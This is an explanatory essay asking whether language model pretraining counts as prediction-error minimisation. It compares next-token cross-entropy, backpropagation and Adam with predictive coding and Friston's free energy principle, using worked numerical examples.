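# Is language model training a form of prediction-error minimisation?

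## How language models are trained and what the prediction-error principle says

A language model is a computer system that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models that are very large neural networks. These networks acquired much of their knowledge through a training procedure that has them predict text, measures the error, and adjusts them slightly, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

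Some neuroscientists and philosophers defend a theory of the brain that sounds much the same. On this theory, the brain has a model of its surroundings, predicts what the senses will deliver, and changes either the model or the surroundings so that the two agree better. The general thesis, which we can call the prediction-error principle, is that a system learns, perceives and acts by minimising prediction error over the long run. Whether language model training is a case of this principle or only looks like one depends on the details of both.

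### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes it as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, usually a word or a fragment of a word. Good predictions often require knowledge. A model needs some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and it needs to have learned that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* to complete a sentence naming the book's author.

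Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits the whole training procedure into 200 lines of code. It trains a tiny language model on 32,000 first names instead of web pages. Its 27 tokens are the letters of the alphabet and a boundary mark that shows where a name begins and ends. The name "emma" becomes six tokens, four letters with a boundary mark on either side. The model predicts each token after the opening mark from the tokens before it, which makes five predictions.

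For each prediction, the network turns the tokens so far into 27 scores, one for every possible next token, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Karpathy's model has 4,192 weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

The program then takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. This number is the token's surprisal. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.08 to "that". The surprisal is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". A token with probability 1 would have a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.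 Karpathy describes it as "how surprised the model is by what actually comes next", and the free energy literature also calls this quantity "surprise", but the word refers to a logarithm and implies no feeling. Pretraining lowers the average surprisal over the training text, which is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss.

To lower the loss, the program computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. Karpathy's illustration has two adjustable numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and a result L = ab + a = 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, so the slope for a is 4. The slope for b is 2. Reducing L therefore means lowering both numbers, with a moving twice as far as b. Lowering each by a hundredth of its slope gives a = 1.96 and b = 2.98, and L drops to about 7.80.

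Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single sweep. It starts at the loss and works back through the network's operations, multiplying slopes according to the chain rule of calculus. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another name from the training data.

At the start of training, microgpt spreads its probability about evenly over the 27 tokens, and the loss is around 3.3, the natural logarithm of 27. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, roughly what it would be if the model were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens. Each step uses a new name, and the program scores that name before it affects the weights, so the improvement does not come from memorising particular names. Large models differ from microgpt in scale and engineering, but in Karpathy's words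 "everything else is just efficiency".

During pretraining, the model's predictions have no effect on what it reads next. Whatever probability it gave to "all", the next prediction uses the word that is actually in the document. Once the model is in use, however, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's output becomes part of its input. The weights no longer change. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network. A model can still get better at a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but no gradient step takes place.

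Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but does not necessarily do what a user asks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers first train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, still aiming to make the right tokens probable. They then train it on feedback, often with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training makes the answers that earned a high reward more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose last training stage works this way, with a program that checks each answer for correctness and supplies the reward. That reward depends on whether the answer passes the check, not on how probable its wording was. Language model training therefore covers more than next-token prediction, and the comparison with the brain is most natural for pretraining.

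### From unconscious inference to the free energy principle

In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that seeing involves inferences we don't know we are making, a process he called unconscious inference. The image on the retina does not determine what is in front of the eye, since a small patch of light could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away. Helmholtz held that we use past experience to resolve this ambiguity. Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, quotes him on how hard it is to tell which parts of a perception come from sensation and which come from "experience and training".

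Present-day versions of the idea use a generative model, a probabilistic account of how observations come about. Suppose it rains on three nights in ten, rain leaves the pavement wet nine times in ten, and a street-cleaning truck wets it on one dry night in ten. These figures make up a small generative model. Rain is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model uses to explain observations. Someone who wakes up to a wet pavement can work backwards to estimate how likely it is that it rained. The model gives wet pavements an overall probability of 0.34, of which rain accounts for 0.27, so the probability that it rained rises from 30 to about 79 per cent. Friston describes perception as this kind of inference, in which recognition reverses the generative model by working from sensations back to their causes.

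A language model is also generative, in that it assigns probabilities to texts and can produce new ones. The pretraining loop compares predicted tokens with actual tokens, but nothing in it explicitly represents a hidden cause such as the rain.

Friston traces one account of how a brain could carry out such an inference back to Donald MacKay and David Mumford. In 1956 MacKay imagined automata that perceive by comparing expected input with actual input, and in 1992 Mumford used a similar idea to explain why the cortex has its layered organisation. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard made the account concrete in 1999 by building a computer model of the visual cortex, and they named the scheme predictive coding.

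Their model is a stack of levels, with the image at the bottom. Each level above the image sends down a prediction of the activity in the level beneath it. The prediction error, which is the difference between the actual activity and the prediction, travels upward. Unlike surprisal, a prediction error has a sign. If a forecaster predicts 18 degrees, the error is +3 on a day that reaches 21 and −3 on a day that reaches 15. Surprisal also depends on how confident the forecast was. An error of three degrees is far more surprising if the forecaster had all but ruled it out than if they had allowed for a wide range of temperatures.

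*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for the prediction errors in the model. They quickly correct each level's current estimate of the world, and they slowly change the connection strengths so that future predictions improve. Inference and learning therefore use the same error signals, which exist at every level.

Rao and Ballard's evidence was that their network reproduced the behaviour of some cells in the visual cortex. In cats and monkeys, certain neurons there respond strongly to a short line but stop responding when the line gets longer, which is odd for cells that detect lines. Rao and Ballard trained their network on patches of natural photographs and found that its error units did the same. In photographs, a short stretch of edge is usually part of a longer one, so the higher level predicts long lines well, leaving little error,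 but predicts an isolated short bar poorly. Of the 32 error units they examined, 28 lost more than half of their response as the bar grew. When the researchers cut the connections that carried predictions downward, the effect disappeared in all but five of those 28. The simulation shows that a predictive network would contain such cells, but it doesn't establish that the cortex is a predictive network, since some other circuit might produce the same responses.

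Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, generalised the scheme. In his 2005 paper, he argues that perceiving and learning both lower a single quantity, variational free energy. Perception lowers it for the current stimulus, and learning lowers its average over all the stimuli the brain has met. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and it is useful because a system can often calculate the bound when it cannot calculate surprisal itself. Friston presents predictive coding as one way to lower free energy.

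Friston later extended his account well beyond the cortex. In the broad form of the free energy principle, he proposed that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Active inference extends the principle to behaviour. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Both responses bring prediction and sensation back into line, and in active inference both are ways of minimising free energy.

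Philosophers then developed this work into a thesis about the mind. Jakob Hohwy starts by observing that an organism is found in only a few of the states it could be in. Fish, for example, are found in water. A fish on a riverbank receives sensory input that is very improbable for an animal of its kind, and it will not live long, so an organism that keeps its surprisal low also stays alive. The brain cannot directly compute that surprisal, because it would have to know how probable each input is across all the situations the creature could ever be in. It can, however, predict its input and compare the prediction with the input it receives. Hohwy concludes that the brain's overall job is to minimise prediction error in the long run, and treats perception and action as ways of doing this. Andy Clark defends a related view, with more emphasis on the role of the body and the environment.

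These ideas are easy to confuse. *A tale of two densities*, a paper on how to interpret the free energy principle, criticises the literature for conflating active inference with predictive coding and with the prediction error minimisation framework of philosophers. The free energy principle is mathematical. Friston said in a 2018 interview that it cannot be falsified, and likened it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, since one can only ask whether a given system conforms to it. Predictive coding is a hypothesis about brain mechanism, and it would be false if the cortex had no neurons that signal errors to the level above. The thesis of Hohwy and Clark concerns what minds fundamentally do, and it could still be true if Rao and Ballard were wrong about the wiring. Finding error neurons would therefore support predictive coding, but it would not confirm the free energy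 principle, because the mathematics does not depend on neurons.

### What is in dispute

Writers disagree about how closely language models match these theories. Rao and colleagues call minimising next-token loss "a form of predictive coding". In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander calls the brain's predictive learning a "very close (not exact) analogue" of next-token prediction. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov classify language models as atypical active inference agents, which act on the world through their outputs but mostly do not perceive the results. In *Generating meaning* (2025), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark and Friston, regard such models as passive and lacking the purposeful, life-sustaining contact with the world that they think genuine understanding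 needs.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Rao and colleagues also criticise current models for lacking integrated action, which is close to what Pezzulo and colleagues find missing. The question "Is training a form of prediction-error minimisation?" can mean at least three things, and someone can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The objective claim is that the quantity training lowers is surprisal or free energy, whatever method is used to lower it. For example, one old and simple type of language model predicts each word from the one before by counting how often the two occurred together in its training text. Those counts give the lowest average surprisal on that text that any model of this type can reach, and the program obtains them without computing any prediction errors.

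The process claim is that training lowers prediction error by the mechanism the principle describes, with predictions and errors at every level. Rao and Ballard's network was designed to work this way. For language models, the claim depends on whether backpropagation is such a mechanism. Backpropagation also sends a signal back through every layer, but it is not obvious that this signal is an error in the same sense or that the layers predict one another.

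The system claim is that the thing being trained is the kind of self-maintaining, acting system the principle is about. Rao and Ballard's network does not fit this description, because two researchers chose its image patches and its computations did not affect which patch came next or whether the network continued to exist. A bacterium that swims towards food is a much better candidate, even though it has no cortex and no stack of levels. For a language model, it is also unclear what the candidate would be. It might be the network during training, the finished model in conversation with a user, or the larger system of models, users and developers that produces the next model.

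## What would make training an instance of the principle

The shortest case for counting language model training as prediction-error minimisation has three lines:

1. Whatever minimises average surprisal is a prediction-error minimiser.
2. Pretraining minimises average surprisal.
3. Therefore pretraining is a case of prediction-error minimisation.

The reasoning is valid, and the claim about pretraining is hard to fault. In the notation of *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the task is to estimate P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of the next token given all previous tokens. Training lowers the average surprisal of the actual tokens under those estimates. "Minimises" is a little strong, because training stops before the loss reaches the network's lowest achievable value, but nobody supposes that brains reach their minimum either.

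The dispute is about whether lowering surprisal is enough to make something a prediction-error minimiser. If we make that true by definition, the old language model that counts which word follows which also qualifies, and the conclusion only restates the claim about pretraining. Defenders of the prediction-error principle usually mean more than this. In *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, an introduction to predictive processing (the family of theories that includes predictive coding), Wiese and Metzinger describe a set of features important to it, though they add that not every account shares them all. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) separate a generalised version of predictive processing from a hierarchical one, and hold that only the hierarchical version makes non-trivial commitments about how a brain implements it. If a prediction-error minimiser must have a hierarchy of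 predictions, the word-counting model is a counterexample to the opening premise, because it lowers surprisal without having one.

### How any loss can become a surprise

A worse problem with relying on surprisal alone is that anyone can construct a surprisal to match the loss. Suppose a training method lowers some loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. We can invent an observation, such as a bell ringing, and stipulate that its probability is exp(−L(θ)), which lies between 0 and 1 provided L is never negative. If the bell always rings, the surprisal of what we observe is −log exp(−L(θ)), which equals L(θ). Every step that lowers the loss therefore lowers the surprisal by the same amount, whatever the loss measures.

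For example, suppose a program shortens a delivery route from 23 kilometres to 7. If L is the route's length in tens of kilometres, the imaginary bell's probability rises from about 0.10 to 0.50 and its surprisal falls from 2.3 to 0.7. The program has "minimised surprise" without receiving any observations while it ran or predicting anything.

The recipe works even for a language model trained to predict as badly as possible. Let L be the average probability that the model gives to the actual next token. L is never negative, so the recipe applies. As training succeeds, L approaches zero and the bell becomes almost certain, while the real text becomes increasingly surprising to the model. A thesis that counts this as surprise minimisation is uninformative about ordinary pretraining. The recipe also covers losses that go below zero, as long as they have a lower bound, because adding a constant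 makes them non-negative. A similar trick turns rewards into probabilities.

Things are different when the probabilities cover real data. Suppose the loss depends on an observation x as well as on θ, and define

p(x) = exp(−L(θ, x)) / Z(θ).

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−L(θ, x)) over every observation that could have occurred, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprisal of x is L(θ, x) + log Z(θ). If Z changes with θ, a step that lowers L may leave the surprisal unchanged or raise it. In general, minimising L is the same as minimising surprisal only if Z does not depend on θ.

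The difference shows up even in a language model with only two possible tokens. Suppose the model gives them scores of 2 and 1, and the token with the score of 2 comes next. To get that token's probability, we raise e to the power of each score and divide the token's result by the total, Z. This gives a probability of 0.73 and a surprisal of 0.31. If developers trained the model only to minimise L, defined as minus the score of the correct token, the model could raise both scores by ten and L would fall from −2 to −12. But the probability would still be 0.73, because the numerator and Z would grow by the same factor. Actual pretraining includes log Z in the loss, so the model can reduce the loss only by moving probability from other tokens to the correct one.

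This suggests that the observations must be data the system receives and the probabilities must be its own. The bell meets neither requirement, since it never rang and the program never assigned it a probability. In pretraining, the tokens come from actual documents and the network computes a probability for each possible token, so the average surprisal of the text meets both requirements.

It is often harder to say whose probabilities they are. An astronomer can assign probabilities to a comet's path without the comet assigning any. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), which mostly criticises how the free energy literature draws the boundary around a system, also separates "inference with a model" from "inference within a model". The astronomer's reasoning is inference with a model. Inference within a model would require the comet itself to infer, and the success of the mathematics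 doesn't establish that it does. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between these readings, and between "being" a model and "having" one. A language model's next-token probabilities seem close to the "having" end, because the software calculates them explicitly and uses them both to train the network and to generate text. Showing that the network has beliefs about hidden causes would need a separate argument, because it doesn't output those beliefs explicitly.

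### Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs

Some claims in the free energy literature are very broad. In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) hold that any neural network that minimises a cost function can be interpreted as performing variational Bayesian inference, given "some prior beliefs". They rely on the complete class theorem from statistical decision theory. A decision rule is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some. According to the theorem, for any admissible rule and cost function, there is some generative model, with some prior beliefs, that makes the rule the best choice.

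The word "some" matters because it allows us to describe even a badly designed network as reasoning well from bad assumptions. Similarly, we can say that a man who carries an umbrella every day in the Sahara is behaving optimally, if we can decide afterwards that he was convinced it was about to rain. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, accepts that a network with arbitrarily chosen genes would have a generative model poorly suited to its environment, and proposes that natural selection improves the model.

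Still, this work is more substantial than the bell example. The observations are the network's real inputs, and Isomura adjusts a constant so that their implied probabilities add up to one, as Z does above. Isomura and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't identify the generative model for a given network. They therefore derive one for a restricted class of networks, with two layers and simplified neurons, in which neural activity encodes beliefs about hidden states. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* applies a model of this kind to experiments on living neurons in a dish.

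That derivation does not cover language models, because they have a different architecture. Only the general theorem still applies, and it does not specify what the network's beliefs would be about. It would apply just as well to a network trained on some other loss.

### What "as if" means

Writings on the free energy principle often describe a system as behaving "as if" it were making inferences. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston addresses whether such systems really infer anything. He explains that the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. His example is the moon, whose motion an astronomer can describe exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Someone landing there needs to know about the craters, but leaving them out introduces no error at the astronomer's scale. Friston thinks inference is, in the same sense,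 an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons.

A thing that persists spends most of its time in a limited range of states. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) describes it as moving, on average, down the slope of surprisal towards the states typical of it. Variational free energy is surprisal plus a KL divergence, which here measures how far an approximate belief about the surroundings is from the exact one. Ramstead and colleagues bring inference into the mathematics by stipulating that this divergence is zero. The slope of free energy then equals the slope of surprisal, so they can replace one with the other and interpret the thing's internal states as an estimate of what is outside it.

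They admit that the step is "seemingly vacuous", but defend it because it gives scientists a tractable way to model things that interact. They also call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction" and say that our model of the system performs it, not necessarily the system itself. On this reading, someone could correctly describe training as free energy minimisation without implying that anything inside the network predicts anything else, so the description might leave the process claim undecided.

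Critics object that a principle this accommodating cannot be falsified, and Friston agrees. He and his colleagues call it "(almost) tautological" in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022). Friston likens it to the principle of stationary action, but Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, think it is more like Noether's theorem. Noether's theorem links symmetries to conservation laws. For example, if the laws of physics are the same at all times, energy is conserved. The free energy principle similarly links a mathematical description of how certain systems change to a description of that change as a descent on free energy. Experiments can't test a mathematical link of this kind, but they can show that a particular system doesn't meet its conditions.

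The usual reply is to judge the principle by the models it yields. Gershman (2019) finds the principle unobjectionable in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* and examines its specific models, which can make wrong predictions. Friston shows how three simplifying approximations turn the general principle into one such model, predictive coding. A brain might not satisfy those approximations.

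This seems to me the right standard because it asks for assumptions that could be wrong, but the reply works only if the resulting models differ from their rivals. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt whether even active inference makes distinctive enough predictions. The paper itself, however, treats active inference as falsifiable and cites attempts to distinguish it from another theory of cognition.

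### What a testable explanation must specify

Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, turns this demand into a checklist for studies that offer predictive processing as a mechanism. Such a study should specify:

1. what is being predicted, and over what timescale;
2. what measurement stands for prediction error, and which way it should move;
3. what kind of uncertainty matters, and how the researchers measure or change it;
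4. how the system reduces the error, whether by updating a perception, learning, acting or sampling new data;
5. at least one prediction that differs from those of a rival explanation.

Samara gives the last item the most weight, using anxiety as her example. On one account, anxious people hold beliefs about threatening bodily states so firmly that new evidence barely changes them. On another, their brains treat signals from the body as unreliable and give them little weight. Both accounts use the vocabulary of predictive processing, and both could fit a finding that anxious people are worse at sensing their heartbeat. But an experiment can distinguish them. If anxious people's beliefs are too rigid, changing what they expect should have a stronger effect than changing the quality of the signal. If the signal gets too little weight, the reverse should be true.

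Pretraining does well on the early items. The network predicts the next token, its error measure is surprisal, the spread of its probabilities shows its uncertainty, and gradient steps reduce the error. But the three-line argument yields no prediction that distinguishes "the network minimises prediction error" from "the network undergoes gradient descent on cross-entropy loss", since any loss curve fits both. Without such a prediction, the argument is a case of the vocabulary substitution Samara warns of, in which researchers rename a familiar construct without saying what the new name adds to the mechanism.

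Samara designed the checklist for verbal explanations in psychology and neuroscience, and she considers it mostly redundant for comparing explicit computational models. Language models are such models, so in principle we could do better than a checklist by writing down a predictive coding network and a network trained by backpropagation and working out where they should differ.

### Five possible relationships

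"Training is a form of prediction-error minimisation" could mean several things, which causes much of the confusion. The strictest reading is that training is an *instance* of the principle, meaning that it satisfies the definition as it stands. The word-counting model, for example, is an instance of surprisal minimisation. Training could also be a *special case*, meaning that the principle's equations reduce to those of training under stated assumptions. Predictive coding is a special case of free energy minimisation in this sense, under the approximations that Friston lists.

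An *as-if description* is weaker, because it can be exact without showing what the parts of the system do, as in the case of the moon.

An *analogy* requires only that two things resemble each other, not that one can be derived from the other. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that theorists of reading have drawn analogies between next-token prediction and the way people anticipate words, and have then taken correlations between the two as evidence for their theory. A correlation could arise because readers predict words much as language models do, or because something else makes the same words both improbable and slow to read. It is easy to miss where an analogy becomes a stronger claim. *Stochastic Surprisal* (2023), for example, says that networks trained to classify their inputs use a loss that "resembles free energy", and then uses the free energy principle to introduce those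 networks.

Finally, the principle can be a *source of design ideas*. Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, uses it to improve mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses which of many subnetworks, called experts, will process each token. An ordinary router looks only at the current token. Wong adds a memory of earlier tokens, a running record of how reliable each expert has been, and a prediction of what will come next. In a small artificial task with four experts, the ordinary router's accuracy in choosing the right expert just before the input changed from one type to another was 0.006. Memory and prediction together raised this to 0.748, while the reliability record added nothing in this task.

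Wong describes the three changes as "inspired by — not strictly derived from" the principle's equations, trains them with ordinary gradients, and does not claim to compute free energy in Friston's strict sense. The improvement is therefore evidence that the changes are useful, but a designer who didn't know Friston's work could have made them. Wong also says that standard routers satisfy none of the three requirements he takes from the principle. That claim makes sense if the principle is a standard that a design can fail to meet, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that every network with a cost function already performs variational inference.

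### What would count for and against each claim

The objective claim needs a derivation. It would gain support if the loss exactly equalled the surprisal of the text under the model's own probabilities, or a free energy with a specified latent variable. The claim would be weaker if, during some stage of training, the loss kept falling while the model assigned lower probability to the text it received, unless someone could show that the loss was a free energy without inventing an observation like the bell.

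Testing the process claim would require looking inside the network. Researchers would have strong support for it if they found that each layer predicts the activity of another, and that the differences between predicted and actual activity drive both the layers' activity and the changes to their weights. Suppose, however, that one layer's activity is very badly predicted by its neighbours but has no effect on the final loss. Predictive coding implies a large error at that layer, whereas backpropagation sends it no signal. If training did not change such a layer, this would be evidence against the process claim, even if the loss were exactly surprisal.

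To test the system claim, we first have to specify which system is the candidate. The claim would be supported if the candidate responded to disturbances by acting on its surroundings to restore the inputs it expects, and if its survival depended on doing so. The principle would not apply to the candidate if it did nothing to change its inputs and continued to exist just as before however surprising they became.

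## Surprise and prediction error in the next-token loss

Pretraining lowers the average surprisal of real text under the network's probabilities. We can use a little algebra to work out how much of that surprisal training can remove, and differentiate the loss to see what kind of signal removes it.

### What training can remove

Suppose that four tokens, A, B, C and D, can follow a certain piece of text, with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An untrained model gives each of them 1/4. If we take logarithms to base 2, surprisal comes out in bits: one bit for a token with probability 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three for 1/8. (Training programs usually take natural logarithms, which express the same quantity in a unit 1.44 times as large.)

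The untrained model's surprisal is 2 bits whichever token comes next, so its expected loss is 2 bits. A model with the true probabilities would have a surprisal of 1 bit half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time and 3 bits the remaining quarter, which averages 1.75 bits. This is the entropy of the next token, and no model can have a lower expected loss. The untrained model's other 0.25 bits come from its wrong probabilities and equal the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's.

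The same split works for any text. Let r(x) be the true probability of a text x and p(x) the probability the model gives it. Since −log p(x) equals −log r(x) + log [r(x)/p(x)], we can average both sides over the texts that r produces and get

expected loss = entropy of r + KL(r‖p).

The weights affect p but not r, so training cannot change the entropy. It can only reduce the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p and r are the same. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety*, "To train a language model is to push a KL divergence down." This divergence compares two distributions over text, whereas the KL divergence in variational free energy involves a belief about hidden states.

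If several models read the same test text, the entropy is the same for all of them, so any difference in loss is a difference in KL divergence. OpenAI recently published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which none of them had trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The whole decrease was in KL divergence. We can't tell how much divergence is left, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code.

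Some divergence may also be impossible to remove in practice. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of two-valued cells with a fixed rule that updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and had the models predict the last row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the entropy is zero and the whole loss is divergence. With rule 15 the loss quickly levelled off at the best possible value, and with rule 54 it kept falling slowly as the models received more computation. With rule 30 the models made no progress. A learner with limited computing power cannot distinguish rule 30's output from noise, even though a few lines of code can produce it.

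Finzi and colleagues also cite studies in which language models reached a lower loss when processing English from left to right than backwards. The entropy of a text is the same in both directions, so the difference in loss must come from the divergence.

### The error at the output

As before, the probability pᵢ of token i is exp(zᵢ)/Z, where zᵢ is its score, or logit, and Z is the total over all the tokens. If token k comes next, its surprisal in natural units is −z_k + log Z. Suppose we raise one score zᵢ slightly. The log Z part rises at the rate exp(zᵢ)/Z, which is just pᵢ. The −z_k part falls at the rate 1 if i is the token that came next, and otherwise stays put. The slope of the loss for each score is therefore

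pᵢ − yᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. A list like y, with a single 1 in it, is a one-hot vector.

In the example, the untrained model predicts (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). If A comes next, the observation is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient is (−3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises A's score and lowers the others. A step of size 1 applied directly to the scores would raise the probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.48 and lower its surprisal from 2 bits to 1.07. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, so a step also affects predictions in other contexts.

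This gradient is the prediction minus the observation, which is a prediction error with the sign reversed. Predictive coding has the same pattern. If a forecaster predicts the temperature as a bell curve with a fixed spread σ, the surprisal of the actual temperature is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, and its slope is (prediction − observation)/σ².

This result depends on the loss, however. If developers trained the same network to reduce the squared difference between p and y, the slope of the loss with respect to each score would contain extra factors as well as the error, and a model that was confident and wrong would receive almost no correction.

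### Where surprisal and error come apart

Suppose training has succeeded and the model gives the true probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. When A comes next, the gradient is (−1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8), and when B comes next, it is (1/2, −3/4, 1/8, 1/8). These individual errors are still large, but their average, weighted by how often each token occurs, is exactly zero. The average surprisal is still 1.75 bits. A model can therefore have nothing left to learn about a text even though every token still has positive surprisal.

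They also differ in scale. Each component of the error lies between −1 and 1, whereas surprisal has no upper limit. If a token with a probability of 0.01 occurs, its surprisal is 6.6 bits and its component of the gradient is −0.99. At a probability of 0.0001, the surprisal doubles to 13.3 bits, but the component only changes to −0.9999.

A high loss is poor evidence of a bad prediction. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) measured how well 80 models predicted newly published text. The best model overall, Gemma-4-31B, had 2.9 times as much surprisal per byte on English fiction as on C++ code. The model may be worse at fiction, or fiction may be harder to predict, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

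Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes someone's mind, which neither of the previous two quantities does. It is the KL divergence between the belief after the observation and the belief before it. In the earlier example, the wet pavement had a probability of 0.34 and so a surprisal of 1.56 bits. It raised the probability of rain from 30 to 79 per cent, a Bayesian surprise of 0.75 bits. For someone who is certain that a coin is fair, every toss has a surprisal of one bit and a Bayesian surprise of zero, because no result changes the belief.

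In the active inference formula that Levine presents for choosing actions, an action scores better the more Bayesian surprise the agent expects from the resulting observations, so the agent has a reason to seek informative ones. The next-token loss has no such term and counts all surprisal equally, whether or not the model can learn anything from it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated keys, which have a great deal of surprisal and almost nothing to learn.

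The surprise people feel also differs from surprisal. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, every possible draw is equally likely and has a surprisal of about 23.7 bits, yet people would be astonished by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and not by an ordinary-looking draw.

### What reaches the hidden layers

The process claim requires predictions and errors at every level, so we need to follow the output error back into the network. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the scores of A, B, C and D with weights of 2, 0, 0 and −1. A small increase in its activity raises A's score by twice that amount and lowers D's by the same amount. With the untrained model's error, (−3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), backpropagation multiplies each weight by the matching error and adds the results:

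2 × (−3/4) + (−1) × 1/4 = −1.75.

Raising the unit's activity by 0.01 would therefore lower the loss by about 0.0175. The −1.75 is the sensitivity of the loss to this unit's activity. It isn't an error about the unit, because nothing in the network predicted how active the unit would be. We didn't need to know the unit's activity to calculate it. If we doubled the unit's outgoing weights and the output probabilities happened to stay the same, the sensitivity would double. A unit with equal weights to all four tokens would have a sensitivity of zero, however strange its activity was, because the four errors add up to zero.

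In layers further from the output, backpropagation multiplies by more slopes and adds contributions from more paths. When microgpt reads "emma", its activity at the first "m" affects its predictions of the second "m", the "a" and the closing boundary mark. The loss's sensitivity to that activity therefore combines the errors from all three predictions. Each hidden layer receives a mixture of prediction errors, weighted by how much its activity affects each prediction.

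We can use a sensitivity to define a target, but because that target comes from the sensitivity, it can't be a prediction that the sensitivity corrects. For example, if the loss would fall when a unit became more active, we can define a slightly higher activity as the one the unit should have had, and call the shortfall an error. We can do the same for any loss that has slopes, including the loss of a model that developers train to predict as badly as possible. In a predictive coding network, another layer makes the prediction before there is any error. So far, the mathematics supports the process claim only at the output.

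### Adam and precision weighting

In predictive processing, an error counts for more when its source is reliable. An unexpected shape, for example, should change someone's beliefs less in fog than in clear daylight. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures this reliability, and the error is multiplied by it. If a forecast is off by three degrees and such forecasts have a standard deviation of one degree, the precision is 1 and the weighted error is 3. If the standard deviation is three degrees, the precision is 1/9 and the weighted error is 1/3.

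Language model training also rescales its signals, in a way that can look like precision weighting. Many training programs, including microgpt, use an optimiser called Adam to turn gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and moves the weight in proportion to the result.

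This does damp noisy signals. If a weight's slope keeps switching between +10 and −10, the average slope stays near zero while the square root of the average squared slope stays at 10. So with common settings, the steps shrink to about a twentieth of their full size.

But Adam divides a slope by its typical size, which can be large even when the slope is perfectly consistent. If the slope for one weight is always exactly 10, it has no variance, so precision weighting would give it as much influence as possible. Adam divides it by 10. A second weight whose slope is always 0.01 moves just as far, because Adam divides that slope by 0.01.

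Precision is also part of a model's expectations about its input. If the forecaster's precision changes, so does the surprisal of a warm day. By contrast, Adam's running averages affect only how the weights change during training, so a developer can delete them afterwards without changing any of the model's probabilities.

The formula at the output is a closer match. If we multiply all the scores by a factor β before converting them to probabilities, the slope of the loss with respect to each original score becomes β times the error. A larger β makes the model more confident and gives its errors more weight, much as a higher precision would.

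### The loss as the length of a code

Surprisal in bits can also be read as the length of a binary code. In the four-token example, we could write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No code begins with another, so a reader can tell where each token ends. Each code's length equals the token's surprisal under the true probabilities. A typical run of eight tokens contains four As, two Bs, one C and one D, and takes 14 bits. A code based on the untrained model's probabilities uses two bits for every token, so the same run takes 16. The two extra bits over eight tokens equal the KL divergence of 0.25 bits per token.

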